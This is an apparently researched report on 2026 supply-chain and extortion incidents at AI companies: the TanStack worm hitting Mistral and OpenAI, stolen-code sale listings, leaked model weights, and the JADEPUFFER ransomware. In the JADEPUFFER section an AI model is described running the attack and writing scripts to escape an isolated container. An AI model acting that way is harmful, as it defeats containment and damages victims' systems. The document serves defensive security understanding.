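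The attack spread from TanStack, whose tools also figured in the GitHub theft. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, the attackers got their own code running inside TanStack's automated release system. They did not need a stolen npm password because the system itself published the malicious versions as if they were genuine. Rami McCarthy (2026), a researcher at Wiz, adds in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that the system gave these versions valid certificates of origin, so a developer who checked the certificates would have found nothing wrong.

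The malicious code was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Researchers call it Mini Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed a tampered package, the worm searched the machine for keys to cloud accounts, GitHub and npm. It sent the keys out through Session, an encrypted messenger with no central server for defenders to shut down.

The worm then used the stolen keys to spread to other people. A GitHub key let it add files to side branches of the victim's repositories, where colleagues were less likely to review them. Those files ran the worm again when another developer opened the project in Visual Studio Code or started Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A publishing key let it release tampered versions of the victim's packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, attributes the worm to TeamPCP.

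At Mistral, the attackers tampered with the packages that customers use to connect their programs to the company's models. The nine npm versions did nothing, because their installer looked for a file by the name used in the TanStack packages. The Python version worked on Linux computers, where loading it downloaded a second program that collected passwords and keys. Each set of packages was online for about three hours.

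SafeDep could not establish how the attackers got permission to publish on PyPI, because the worm it analysed did not look for PyPI passwords. The attackers may have had some access to Mistral's accounts before 11 May.

The tampered packages also revealed the intrusion, because they were publicly visible in the registries and SafeDep's automated checks flagged the burst of new versions that night. If a thief had used the same keys only to copy repositories, Mistral would not have had this warning.

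### The advisory and the listing

Mistral's advisory and TeamPCP's listing appeared within about two days of each other.

| Date in 2026 | Mistral | TeamPCP |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | | Tampered npm packages appeared after 22:00 UTC |
| 12 May | Published its advisory | A tampered Python package appeared after midnight UTC; all the tampered packages were offline by 04:00 |
| 13 May | Recorded the incident as mitigated | |
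| 14 May | Updated the advisory and closed the investigation | Hackread reported a sale listing a few hours old |
| About 21 May | | The deadline for finding a buyer passed |

Mistral AI's advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), lists the versions customers should remove and the keys they should replace. Mistral concluded that the attack involved one developer's device and had "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". The advisory doesn't mention stolen repositories.

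TeamPCP asked for $25,000, half its later minimum for GitHub's code. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the price was negotiable and the group promised to sell to only one buyer. If nobody bought the files within a week, the group said it would release them free on criminal forums. It also invited Mistral to buy them, which made the post an extortion demand as well as a sale listing.

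The group offered little proof. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that the post listed files but included no samples to download. The names included "mistral-finetune-internal", "mistral-inference-internal" and "chatbot-security-evaluation". Hackread thought they looked consistent with a real company's internal work, but such names are easy to invent. Even if they were real, someone with a stolen key could have listed the repositories without copying them.

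The listing was probably public before Mistral finished its investigation. Apostol's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* reports on the listing and quotes an earlier version of the advisory, which gave the findings of the "current investigation". If the listing did come first, Mistral left the alleged theft out of the final version after TeamPCP had advertised the files.

### What Mistral told reporters

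After the listing appeared, Mistral confirmed in a statement to BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a system it used to manage code, according to both TechRadar and ForkLog's *A fake OpenAI repository spread an infostealer, Mistral AI faced extortion*. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, the user data it managed, or its research and testing environments.

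Neither account names the repositories that Mistral considered core or reports that Mistral confirmed the figure of 450. "Core" might mean the code behind Mistral's main models, in which case the company was contradicting much of the listing. It might instead mean the code that its products run on, which would leave out experiments and client work. Thieves could also have copied training code without entering a research environment, because a code repository is separate from the computers on which researchers train models.

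The statement and the advisory's "no impact" could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Many companies keep their code with an outside hosting service and might not count that service as their own infrastructure. TeamPCP said the files came from "mistralai" and "mistral-solutions", which look like account names on such a service. The advisory was also written for customers who might have installed a tampered package, and the theft of Mistral's internal code posed less direct danger to them.

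Mistral therefore had its first sign of intrusion by 12 May, before anyone reported the listing. It also had reason to suspect theft, because it knew the worm collected keys and had affected a developer's device. An obvious next step would have been to check which repositories that developer's keys opened and whether anyone had copied those repositories. Mistral has not said when it checked. The listing was the first public sign that someone had taken its repositories, and may have been Mistral's first sign too.

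According to Wiz research summarised by McCarthy, TeamPCP used keys from its earlier attacks to copy repositories in bulk, and deleted the logs of automated jobs it had run on GitHub. If it did the same at Mistral, the company may have had trouble establishing how much was stolen.

Mistral could also have heard from Google. A Mandiant analyst had infiltrated TeamPCP in March 2026 and gained access to the server where the group kept stolen credentials, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). Google first alerted companies such as Amazon and Microsoft so that they could cancel the credentials that gave access to their services. It then sent several hundred notifications to the victims. It is not publicly known whether Mistral received one, or when.

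### Two employee devices at OpenAI

The same attack reached OpenAI, which published its findings on 13 May in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The malicious code had affected two employees' devices, and OpenAI found unauthorised access to some of the internal repositories those employees could open. It concluded that the attackers had taken a limited number of credentials from those repositories but no other information or code.

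OpenAI isolated the devices, replaced the credentials in the affected repositories and hired an outside forensic firm. The repositories held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. This exposure was serious because criminals had used Nvidia's stolen certificates to disguise malware. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused its certificates, but it replaced them and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

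Within two days of the attack, OpenAI had publicly described the intrusion, the theft and its extent, while Mistral's advisory described only the intrusion. OpenAI may have had better records, or Mistral may have reached similar findings and kept them private. Mistral may also have had more to investigate, since the worm had tampered with its packages.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's conclusion that it lost only credentials. TeamPCP advertised Mistral's code and would probably have advertised OpenAI's too if it had stolen any. This supports OpenAI's conclusion only weakly, because a thief with a private buyer wouldn't need to advertise.

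OpenAI had been introducing a safeguard that makes developers' machines wait before installing newly released packages, but the two devices did not have it yet. The tampered Mistral packages were available for only about three hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept them off a customer's machines. In late July, GitHub added a three-day wait to Dependabot, its tool for updating packages automatically (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

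### What the advertised code could be worth

Mistral has not confirmed what the archive contained. TeamPCP said it included code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models, along with future projects. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of training that adapts an existing model to a particular task or style.

| Type of code | What a rival might learn | What an attacker might look for |
|---|---|---|
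| Training | How Mistral filters data, divides work among processors and chooses settings | Keys to data stores and rented computers |
| Fine-tuning | How it adapts a general model to a customer's needs | Examples of customers' data left in the code |
| Testing | Which abilities and weaknesses it measures | Safety tests, and the kinds of misuse they leave out |
| Running models | How it makes answers faster and cheaper | Flaws in the software that receives users' requests |
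| Client projects | Whom it is trying to win as customers, and with what | Details of how its software connects to a client's systems |

The settings might be the most valuable part for a rival. Developers use a lot of computing time to find out which mixture of data works, how quickly to adjust the weights and how to keep a long training run from failing. Someone with Mistral's final settings could skip some of those experiments. Notes on failed experiments could also help, since researchers rarely publish them.

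To reproduce a model, a buyer of the code would also need suitable data and enough processors, and would probably have to rewrite the parts that depend on Mistral's own systems. Training methods also go out of date quickly, and rivals can learn some of them from published research or by hiring staff.

The archive also probably did not contain the weights of a large model. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The whole archive was about 5 gigabytes, an average of 11 megabytes per repository. It could have held a very small model or a compressed version of a somewhat larger one, but TeamPCP did not advertise any weights.

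The code for running a model is useless without weights, but Mistral lets anyone download the weights of many of its models, so a buyer could try the code on those. For these models, the training methods and data are among the main secrets Mistral has left. The theft of training code could therefore hurt Mistral more than the theft of these weights.

Some of the archive may have had little value. One file in the listing, "xformers", has the same name as a free software library from Meta. Others appeared to be internal versions of tools that Mistral publishes. The number of repositories, 450, is therefore a poor measure of how many secrets they contain.

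Established AI companies would take a serious legal risk by buying the code, and their own methods might be as good. Criminals would have fewer qualms and could use it sooner. GajShield's *TeamPCP hackers advertise Mistral AI code repos for sale* points out that stolen code can reveal passwords, security assumptions and connections to other systems. The file "pfizer-rfp-2025", for instance, may relate to a proposal for the drug company Pfizer. If it described Pfizer's systems, it could have helped someone attack them, as Red Hat's consulting reports could have for its clients' systems.

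### Did anyone buy the files?

No public evidence shows that TeamPCP sold the files in May or released them when its deadline passed. *Mistral AI menacé par une fuite de 450 dépôts privés* (Durand, 2026) still described the release as a threat on 22 June, a month after the deadline. This is weak evidence that the files had not been sold or released, because articles about a leak often repeat old threats and a private sale would leave no public trace.

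TeamPCP's known finances don't settle the matter either, because a $25,000 sale would fit any of the following figures. Austin Larsen, a Google analyst, estimated that the group had made only a few tens of thousands of dollars from extortion, according to Mon Guide Finance. Its alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity that he had earned about $20,000 in all. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reports that police suspect more, and that one of their charges against him concerns criminal proceeds of at least $100,000.

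TeamPCP had stolen far more than it could easily turn into money. Australian police estimate that the group took more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. TeamPCP gave other groups access to its data in return for a share of the ransoms. One of them, ShinyHunters, carried out its own extortion without paying TeamPCP its share, then publicly broke with the group.

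Larsen described TeamPCP to KrebsOnSecurity as a community of skilled individuals, not a crew under one operator. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought its members wanted a mixture of money, disruption, attention and ideological satisfaction. Some people in a chat the group used taunted victims on X before the press reported the attacks. A member might therefore announce a theft that a more disciplined criminal would keep quiet. TeamPCP's promise to sell Mistral's files to a single buyer was unreliable because, with so many people involved, the group could not be sure of destroying every copy, even if it wanted to.

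### The September listing

On 26 August 2026, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being leading members of TeamPCP. On 17 September, someone posted a new listing titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" on a criminal forum.

The seller claimed to have all of Mistral's source code. Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems, Baba Aissa (2026) reported the next morning in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. The company said its investigation had found no evidence of a compromise, according to a press summary in Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media*.

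*Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported on 22 September that the code on sale closely resembled the May material. The resemblance supports Mistral's denial, because a seller with old files would not have needed to break in again. It doesn't prove the denial, since a new intruder could have copied files unchanged since May. Evidence of a new theft would have to come from Mistral's logs or from material in the samples that was written after the first theft. Mistral issued its denial within about a day, which was long enough to compare the samples with known files but probably too short to rule out every intrusion.

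If the samples were genuine and came from the May theft, they also strengthen TeamPCP's original claim, for which the group had shown only file names. At least one copy would have survived the deadline, the arrests and the promise of an exclusive sale. The September seller could have been a remaining member, a partner with access to the group's data, or someone who had bought the files.

The second listing was not the first sign of a theft, but Mistral still had to investigate it as though it might be. Anyone with a copy of the May files can advertise them again under a new name, and each time Mistral will have to work out whether the seller has anything new.

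## Model weights: the NovelAI leak and ransomware aimed at model files

TeamPCP advertised Mistral's training code but no weights. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a thief demanding payment to keep stolen model weights private, though one may have happened without becoming public. The known cases involve weights that somebody gave away, weights that intruders accessed without making any known demand, and ransomware built to lock model files.

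### The nearest cases: ASUS and Fireworks

On 2 December 2025 the Everest ransomware group added ASUS, a Taiwanese maker of computers and phones, to its leak site and claimed to have a terabyte of data. The group's description of the files, quoted in Security Affairs' *ASUS confirms vendor breach as Everest gang leaks data*, lists "AI models & weights" alongside source code, test videos, crash reports and camera calibration data. The group said some of the material came from the chipmaker Qualcomm and ArcSoft, which makes imaging software.

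Everest gave ASUS 24 hours to make contact. When the deadline passed, the group released the whole collection, which then circulated on Russian-language criminal forums, according to Hackread's *Everest Ransomware Leaks 1TB of Stolen ASUS Data*.

ASUS said that a hack of one of its suppliers had affected some of the camera source code for its phones. The statement, which Cyber Daily quotes, does not mention weights, and Hackread did not examine the files. Judging by the rest of the list, any weights in the collection probably belonged to small models that process photographs on a phone. Everest was extorting ASUS, but there is no sign that any weights gave the group much of its leverage.

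The evidence that intruders reached weights is better for Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company whose October 2026 breach led to a lawsuit. When Fireworks published its first notice on 9 October, it had found misuse of internal credentials but no sign that model data had leaked, according to Yang (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. On 9 November, Fireworks said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Yang describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

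The investigation therefore took at least a month to reach a finding about the models. Meanwhile, in a second break-in on 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' research machines through a cloud provider that hosted them and ran their own program there, which exposed more customer data. Yang said Fireworks detected this break-in the same day.

Fireworks blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group seeking money, but none of these accounts mentions a ransom demand. Yang says the group wanted access tokens for AI models, which it could resell. Buyers can then use the models at the victim's expense. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google's finding that the fraudulent charges at some organisations exceeded $100,000 in a single day. Such a victim may first learn of the theft from its cloud provider's bill.

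Fireworks itself told customers about the breaches. One customer, the software company Notion, says Fireworks told it about an incident on 2 November and warned it four days later that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data. If the group copied any unfinished models, it is not known to have publicly offered them for sale or threatened to release them.

### NovelAI: a commercial model becomes a free download

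The best-known theft of weights from a company took place in October 2022. The victim was NovelAI, a subscription service run by the American company Anlatan, which started with AI-written stories. On 3 October it launched an image generator that specialised in anime. Within days, users were sharing a public download of its code and the weights of its image models through the forum 4chan.

NovelAI said that an intruder had breached its GitHub account and other repositories on 6 October. It did not say what had alerted it, and its statement already described a leak, so it may have found the intruder before the leak or learned of the theft when everyone else did. No ransom demand is publicly known, and neither the thief nor the motive has been established. The files appear to have been leaked without a demand for money, but the public record would be the same if NovelAI had ignored a private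 one.

The thief did not have to explain much about the files, because NovelAI had built its image generator by further training Stable Diffusion, a model whose weights and code were already public. People with the free Stable Diffusion software could run NovelAI's version at home by changing a few settings.

Users could also check that the leaked files were real. NovelAI's image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. If two people use the same weights, description, settings and seed, they should get almost the same picture. Users tried to reproduce, with the leaked files, a picture that NovelAI's service had made of Asuka, a character from the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. This became known as the "Hello Asuka" test. A close match was strong evidence that the files were real,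 because a different model would have produced a different picture from the same noise. A mismatch was harder to interpret, since one wrong setting could cause it.

The only thing the test needed from NovelAI was a picture from its public service, so the company could not leave people unsure whether the leak was genuine, as victims of document theft sometimes can.

Hobbyists then used the weights to make other models. They trained them further on new pictures and merged them with other versions of Stable Diffusion, which can be as simple as averaging each weight in one model with the corresponding weight in another. The resulting models had new names and behaved differently, but part of each came from the stolen file. Many of the anime models that people shared over the next few years are thought to descend from NovelAI's, though their makers often gave little or no account of what they had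 mixed.

One of these was Anything v3.0. A discussion of it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces what it presents as a copyright complaint that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November 2022 about leaked NovelAI files. Other users in the discussion called the poster a spammer and denied that Anlatan had sent the model's maker anything. There is firmer evidence of a later takedown notice, which GitHub (2022) recorded under NovelAI's name on 30 November, 55 days after the break-in. GitHub first contacted the owners of some or all of the affected repositories to give them a chance to make changes.

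A takedown notice can remove a file from one website, but not the copies on people's own computers. Notices are also hard to write for merged models, because the owner has to show that some of the weights are its own.

### LLaMA and miqu: leaks by people who had access

Two other famous leaks of weights, in 2023 and 2024, involved no known break-in. In both cases, the owner had given copies to outsiders, and one of those copies was leaked.

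Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta's systems would have recorded a permitted download by an approved applicant, with no intruder to detect.

The post named the model, and a researcher who had the official files compared them with the leaked ones and told reporters that they matched. Meta said it would keep sharing its models with researchers, and it sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights or helped people download them. The notices did little to slow the spread. Within days, a programmer had released free software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

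In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and allowed most companies to use it commercially. The leak may have influenced that decision, since it had shown how much outside developers would do with the weights. But Meta already shared its research models widely and had business reasons to want other companies to build on them.

The second leak surfaced in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. People who tried it noticed that it used the same instruction format as Mistral AI's models. Its answers and test scores also resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as a paid service. These similarities suggested that miqu came from Mistral, but a developer could have produced similar results by training a different model on Mistral Medium's answers.

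Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had made by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored less precisely to make the file smaller. Mensch also said that it was watermarked, so it contained some hidden mark that could help Mistral recognise it. He left a comment on the model's Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might consider giving credit, rather than demanding its removal.

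Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and Mistral was already replacing it. A developer whose best model leaked would have much more to lose, and might not want to help strangers by confirming what they had found.

No demand is known to have come before either leak, and neither leaker seems to have wanted money. The public post was the natural first sign for the owner, because security staff looking for intruders would have had little reason to notice an approved researcher or a paying customer using a copy the company had sent them.

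### JADEPUFFER: ransomware with a list of model formats

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an attacker that used ransomware designed for AI systems. Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER and classes it as "agentic", meaning that an AI model carries out the attack by choosing commands, reading the results and correcting its mistakes. Expel objects in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that a human operator still directs the AI model. Both descriptions can be true if a person chose the target and aim and left the individual steps to the model.

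JADEPUFFER got in through Langflow, a free tool for building applications on language models. Old versions have a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the program over a network run code on its server without logging in. In May 2025, more than a year before the attack, CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. Langflow is useful to attackers because it often holds keys to AI services, cloud accounts and databases.

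In the first attack, the attacker encrypted the contents of a database and left the ransom note in a new table named "README_RANSOM". Paying would not have recovered the data, because the attacker had not kept the key. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* lists a Bitcoin address in the note, while Expel says there was none.

After Sysdig published its findings on 3 July, the attacker returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built program called ENCFORGE. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), Sysdig's report on the second attack, explains that ENCFORGE chooses files by their extensions, the letters after the dot in a file name. Its built-in list of about 180 extensions includes the following:

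| Kind of file | Some of the extensions | What the victim could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training checkpoints | .safetensors, .gguf, .ckpt, .pt | A finished model, or the point that a training run had reached |
| Training data | .parquet, .arrow, .tfrecord | The examples needed to train the model again |
| Search indexes | .faiss | The index an AI application uses to find related documents |
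| Ordinary work files | .pages, .numbers, .xcodeproj | Documents, spreadsheets and app projects |

The program selects files by extension, so it can't distinguish a hobby project's model from a company's main product if both have the same extension. The attacker can add extensions for a particular victim, and the example in the program's help text is a format for LoRA adapters, small files of extra weights that adapt a model to a task. Clark takes this example as evidence that the program's author had AI systems in mind, which seems right, since an ordinary office has no such files.

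ENCFORGE closes any programs that have the files open, then encrypts parts of each file and adds ".locked" to its name. Encrypting only parts is quicker and still makes the file unusable. The program locks the encryption key with a built-in public key, and only the attacker's matching private key can unlock it. Someone who paid might therefore get the files back, unlike the victim of the first attack.

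### What the attacker took and what it asked for

Clark found no evidence that JADEPUFFER copied any models. ENCFORGE contains no code for sending files over a network, and Sysdig saw no copying by other means during the session and no leak site. The attacker did search the server for passwords and cloud keys, which could have given it access to other places where a company keeps its models, but Clark does not report that it used them to take any.

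In the ransom note, the attackers told the victim to send an email and wait for payment instructions. They threatened to delete the decryption key if the victim did not write within seven days. They named no price and did not threaten to publish anything. They were demanding payment to make the files usable again, which is a different crime from data extortion.

It's also unclear whether ENCFORGE encrypted anyone's model, and Clark names no victim. The attacker's first attempt to download the program failed, and the attacker's server stored it under a slightly different name from the one requested. The AI model then spent about five and a half minutes writing a series of scripts to break out of the isolated compartment in which Langflow was running. The last script was meant to copy ENCFORGE to the main system, run it and count the locked files. Clark calls the escape method "working" but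 does not report the count.

The server may also have been a decoy. Sysdig attributes the first attack to an AI model partly because the attacker understood text planted on the system, and researchers plant text on machines they expect attackers to visit. The report is good evidence that a criminal has built a tool for locking up models, but much weaker evidence that a company has lost a model to it.

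Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one fine-tuned business model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000. The $500,000 figure that accompanies the case is the top of that range, not a ransom or a measured loss. Clark says the range reflects the price of rented processors over several training runs and the wages of the engineers who manage them. He does not give the number of runs, the hours or the rates, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The opening of his report puts the cost at "upwards of" $500,000, although his range ends at that figure.

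The cost could be higher if the attacker locked several models at once, or if the victim had stored the only copy of its training data on the same machine. It could be close to nothing if the victim had an offline copy of the model. Clark, whose company sells security software, writes that locked models often can't be restored from backups, but he also advises keeping offline copies. A finished model is easy to back up because its weights don't change until somebody trains it again. The victim would lose much more if the attack interrupted a long training run whose latest checkpoints were all on one system.

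### Why encryption announces itself and copying does not

A program can't run a model from an encrypted file. A model already loaded into a processor's memory may keep running for a while, but ENCFORGE closes programs that hold the files open, and any later attempt to load the weights will fail. Staff investigating the fault will then find the ransom note.

Copying weights only requires reading them, which a company's own machines do all the time. A server reads the whole file whenever it starts up, and engineers copy models between machines for testing. Copying also leaves the original working. Clark recommends an alarm for the sudden appearance of ".locked" files in folders that hold models. That alarm would catch ENCFORGE, but not a thief who only read the folder.

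A company may notice the theft from its outgoing traffic, depending on the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and would take about two minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A model with a trillion weights would take about four and a half hours, or longer if the thief slowed the transfer to avoid attention. The company is more likely to notice the larger transfer if it monitors the right connection and does not routinely send files of that size to other data centres.

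The two crimes also call for different defences. A backup removes most of the attacker's leverage if the weights are encrypted, but it doesn't help against a thief who threatens to publish them. A company that finds its models encrypted has a reason to search its logs for earlier copying, which it might never have done if the intruder had left the files alone.

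## Checking whether a claimed theft is real, and when it must be reported

When someone offered Mistral's code for sale again in September, the company had files from May to compare it with. A company has much less evidence to check when a group names it without showing any stolen files, as a ransomware group called The Gentlemen did when it added Nvidia to its leak site on 18 November 2026.

The entry described in *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026) had Nvidia's logo, stock ticker and revenue, a contact address on an encrypted messenger, and a countdown with about 238 hours left. The space for the stolen data was marked "DATA INFO – SOON". The group gave no sample, no date for the attack and no indication of which part of Nvidia it claimed to have reached.

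Nvidia replied the next day. *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim* (Ferris, 2026) quotes the company as "investigating an incident that may have affected a third-party partner". Nvidia had found no sign that its own systems or networks were affected. The public listing did not mention a partner, so Nvidia must have learned of one from another source. It may have known about the incident before the listing appeared, or it may have started asking its partners that day. *Nvidia dans le viseur du rançongiciel The Gentlemen* (Baros, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not name the partner or say whether any data connected with Nvidia had been exposed.

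### What followed the deadline

The countdown ended on 28 November. The Gentlemen are not publicly known to have released Nvidia's files, and nothing the group had posted by 4 December confirmed a breach, according to EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026). The missed deadline makes a bluff more likely but doesn't prove one. The partner might have paid, the group might still have been negotiating, or it might have found its files worthless.

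On 3 December a second group, INC Ransom, listed Nvidia with much more detail.

| | The Gentlemen | INC Ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Listed Nvidia | 18 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Deadline | 28 November | About 24 December |
| Files claimed | Not described | About 650 gigabytes from projects dated 2019 to 2026 |
| Proof offered | None | 25 images, and phone numbers said to belong to Nvidia staff |
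| Nvidia's response by 4 December | Investigating a possible incident at a partner | None specific to this claim |

INC Ransom said it had parts lists, design files, firmware (the software built into hardware) and plans for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's platform for AI data centres. It also claimed to have documents about Nvidia's joint projects with Oracle and Meta. Le Monde Informatique's *NVIDIA : INC Ransom revendique le vol de 650 Go de données* (2026) notes that such documents would not mean anyone had broken into Oracle or Meta.

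The images are better evidence than an empty page, but the files they show may not have come from Nvidia's own network. Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA дали 3 недели на размышления*, reports that Rasa Jurgutytė, a researcher at the news site Cybernews, saw parts lists and probable data-centre layouts in the images, along with the name of Ingrasys, a known Nvidia supplier. The article adds that the origin of the files is unclear. A supplier would normally hold parts lists and layouts for the equipment it builds, so a thief could have taken all of this from a supplier without breaching Nvidia's network, as REvil took Apple's drawings from Quanta. But Ingrasys would also appear in Nvidia's own documents.

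INC Ransom said its intrusion was unrelated to earlier incidents. Antipov points out that Nvidia's November statement doesn't address the December claim, though some later coverage conflated the two. INC Ransom's claim deserves slightly more weight than The Gentlemen's because the consultancy Accenture confirmed a limited breach that same week after a similar claim by INC Ransom.

### Invented, inflated and recycled claims

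Some groups make up the whole theft. In February 2024 a new group called Mogilevich claimed to have taken 189 gigabytes from Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, including source code, passwords and payment details, but showed no files. Epic investigated and said there was "zero evidence" for the claim and that the group had not contacted it. Within days, Mogilevich admitted that it had hacked none of the companies on its site. Its members called themselves professional fraudsters and said they had used famous names to get attention. They said they had defrauded other criminals by selling them access to ransomware tools that didn't exist and a database they had never stolen.

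The confession came from people who admitted that they made their money by lying, but it fits what Epic found. It also shows that Mogilevich didn't need Epic to pay. A company therefore can't dismiss a claim merely because it has received no demand, or believe one merely because the group has built a leak site.

Inflated claims are harder to deal with because they are partly true. In spring 2026, ShinyHunters offered "millions of real user records" from GeForce Now, Nvidia's service for playing games over the internet, and said it had taken the entire database. Nvidia investigated and found that the problem was limited to systems run by a partner in Armenia, according to PC Gamer's *The same group that tried to ransom Rockstar over GTA 6*. Ferris reports that the partner's breach exposed some Armenian users' names, contact details and dates of birth. The thieves had overstated the theft,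 but customers who heard only that Nvidia's own services were unaffected might not have realized there had been one.

A group can also publish real files but name the wrong victim. In June 2024 LockBit claimed to have 33 terabytes of data from the US Federal Reserve, but the files it published came from Evolve Bank & Trust, a bank in Arkansas.

Extortionists can also present old files as evidence of a new theft. After Lapsus$ published Nvidia's source code in 2022, another group, Stormous, said it had Nvidia source code and customer data. CyberInsider's *Stormous ransomware claims it has stolen NVIDIA source code* reports that the group insisted in an email that this was a new hack. By then anyone could download the Lapsus$ archive, so a sample of the code could have indicated a new break-in only if it contained something the archive lacked.

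Leaked chats examined in Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* indicate that the Gentlemen group used data stolen from a British software consultancy to attack a company in Turkey. During negotiations, the group portrayed the consultancy as the source of the break-in, offered the Turkish company proof and encouraged it to consider legal action. The proof might have been genuine, but the group used it to turn one victim against another.

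Aras Nazarovas, another Cybernews researcher, told his own publication that The Gentlemen had previously exaggerated claims, misidentified victims and reused stolen information. Matthews quotes his guess that the Nvidia listing would turn out to involve misattributed data or a small breach. The listing contained no data, so Nazarovas based his guess on the group's record.

### Why groups bluff, and why they show samples

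*Double-Sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2023) models such threats as a game in which the victim often can't tell whether the attacker copied any files, and the attacker often can't tell what the files are worth to the victim. The attacker can try to convince the victim that files were copied by sending a signal, such as a proof sample.

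Suppose a company would pay up to $1 million to keep certain designs private if it were sure the thief had them and would keep quiet once paid. If it believes that one in five such claims is genuine, then without further evidence it would pay at most $200,000. A convincing sample of the designs could raise that limit toward $1 million.

Now suppose that nine in ten genuine thieves show a convincing sample, while one in twenty bluffers fakes one. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 are genuine, and 180 of those come with a convincing sample. Of the 800 bluffs, 40 come with a convincing fake. A company that sees a convincing sample should therefore put the chance of a real theft at 180 in 220, or 82%, and would pay up to about $820,000. Without one, the chance falls to 20 in 780, or under 3%, and the company would pay no more than about $26,000.

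A genuine thief therefore gains a lot by showing a sample, so a claim without one is less credible. This is why The Gentlemen's empty page was weak evidence. Groups still bluff because it takes almost no effort. A group can list a hundred companies in an afternoon and wait for some of them to write back. It may also profit from people other than the named company, as Mogilevich did, or want a famous name on its site to attract affiliates, the outside criminals who carry out attacks for a share of the ransom.

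Real thieves also sometimes withhold samples, which makes bluffers harder to identify. A sample can show investigators which server to examine, and the thief may then lose access that still works. It can also show the victim that the thief took nothing important. A thief who doesn't know which files matter can find out if the company replies within the hour to a screenshot of one project and ignores the rest. Much of the bargaining consists of finding out how badly the victim wants a deal. In one negotiation in the chats that Check Point Research examined, The Gentlemen opened at $250,000 and received $190,000.

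An extortion group that plans to stay in business has some reason to be honest about what it has stolen, since victims won't pay a known liar. But a group that has ruined its reputation can easily start again under a new name.

### Checking a claim about code

The company named in a claim has an advantage over outside analysts because it can compare the sample line by line with the originals in its own repositories. Journalists have to judge a sample by whether it looks like real internal work, which is no longer a sound test because a language model can write plausible code and file names in minutes.

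A file list is the weakest kind of sample. If the names and folders exactly match a private repository, including odd abbreviations and spelling mistakes, someone has seen the repository or a description of it. But, as with TeamPCP's list of Mistral's files, the names don't prove that anyone copied the contents, and file lists also appear in error logs and emails to suppliers. Internal names, such as the code name of an unreleased product, have the same weakness, since dozens of people outside the company may know them.

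The contents of a file are stronger evidence once the company has ruled out other places the thief could have found them, such as the company's public code, open-source libraries, software kits it gives customers, and earlier leaks. A useful test is to choose a file the thief hasn't shown and ask for a few lines from the middle.

The change history can also show where a thief's copy of the code came from. Most software teams use Git, which records each change to the code as a commit. Git gives every commit an identifier, which it calculates from the files, the author, the date, the message and the previous commit's identifier. Altering anything in an old commit therefore changes its identifier and those of all the commits that build on it. If the thief's copy contains the right identifiers and the files that produce them, it came from the company's repository or a copy of it.

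The theft cannot have happened before the latest commit in the sample was made. If the thief shows a complete copy, the company can also look for the first commit missing from it. Suppose the copy contains a change that reached the server at 14:10 on a Tuesday but lacks one that arrived at 14:25. The thief, or whoever supplied the thief, probably copied the repository during those 15 minutes, so the company can search the logs from that period for the account responsible. For a busy repository, this can narrow months of logs to a few entries.

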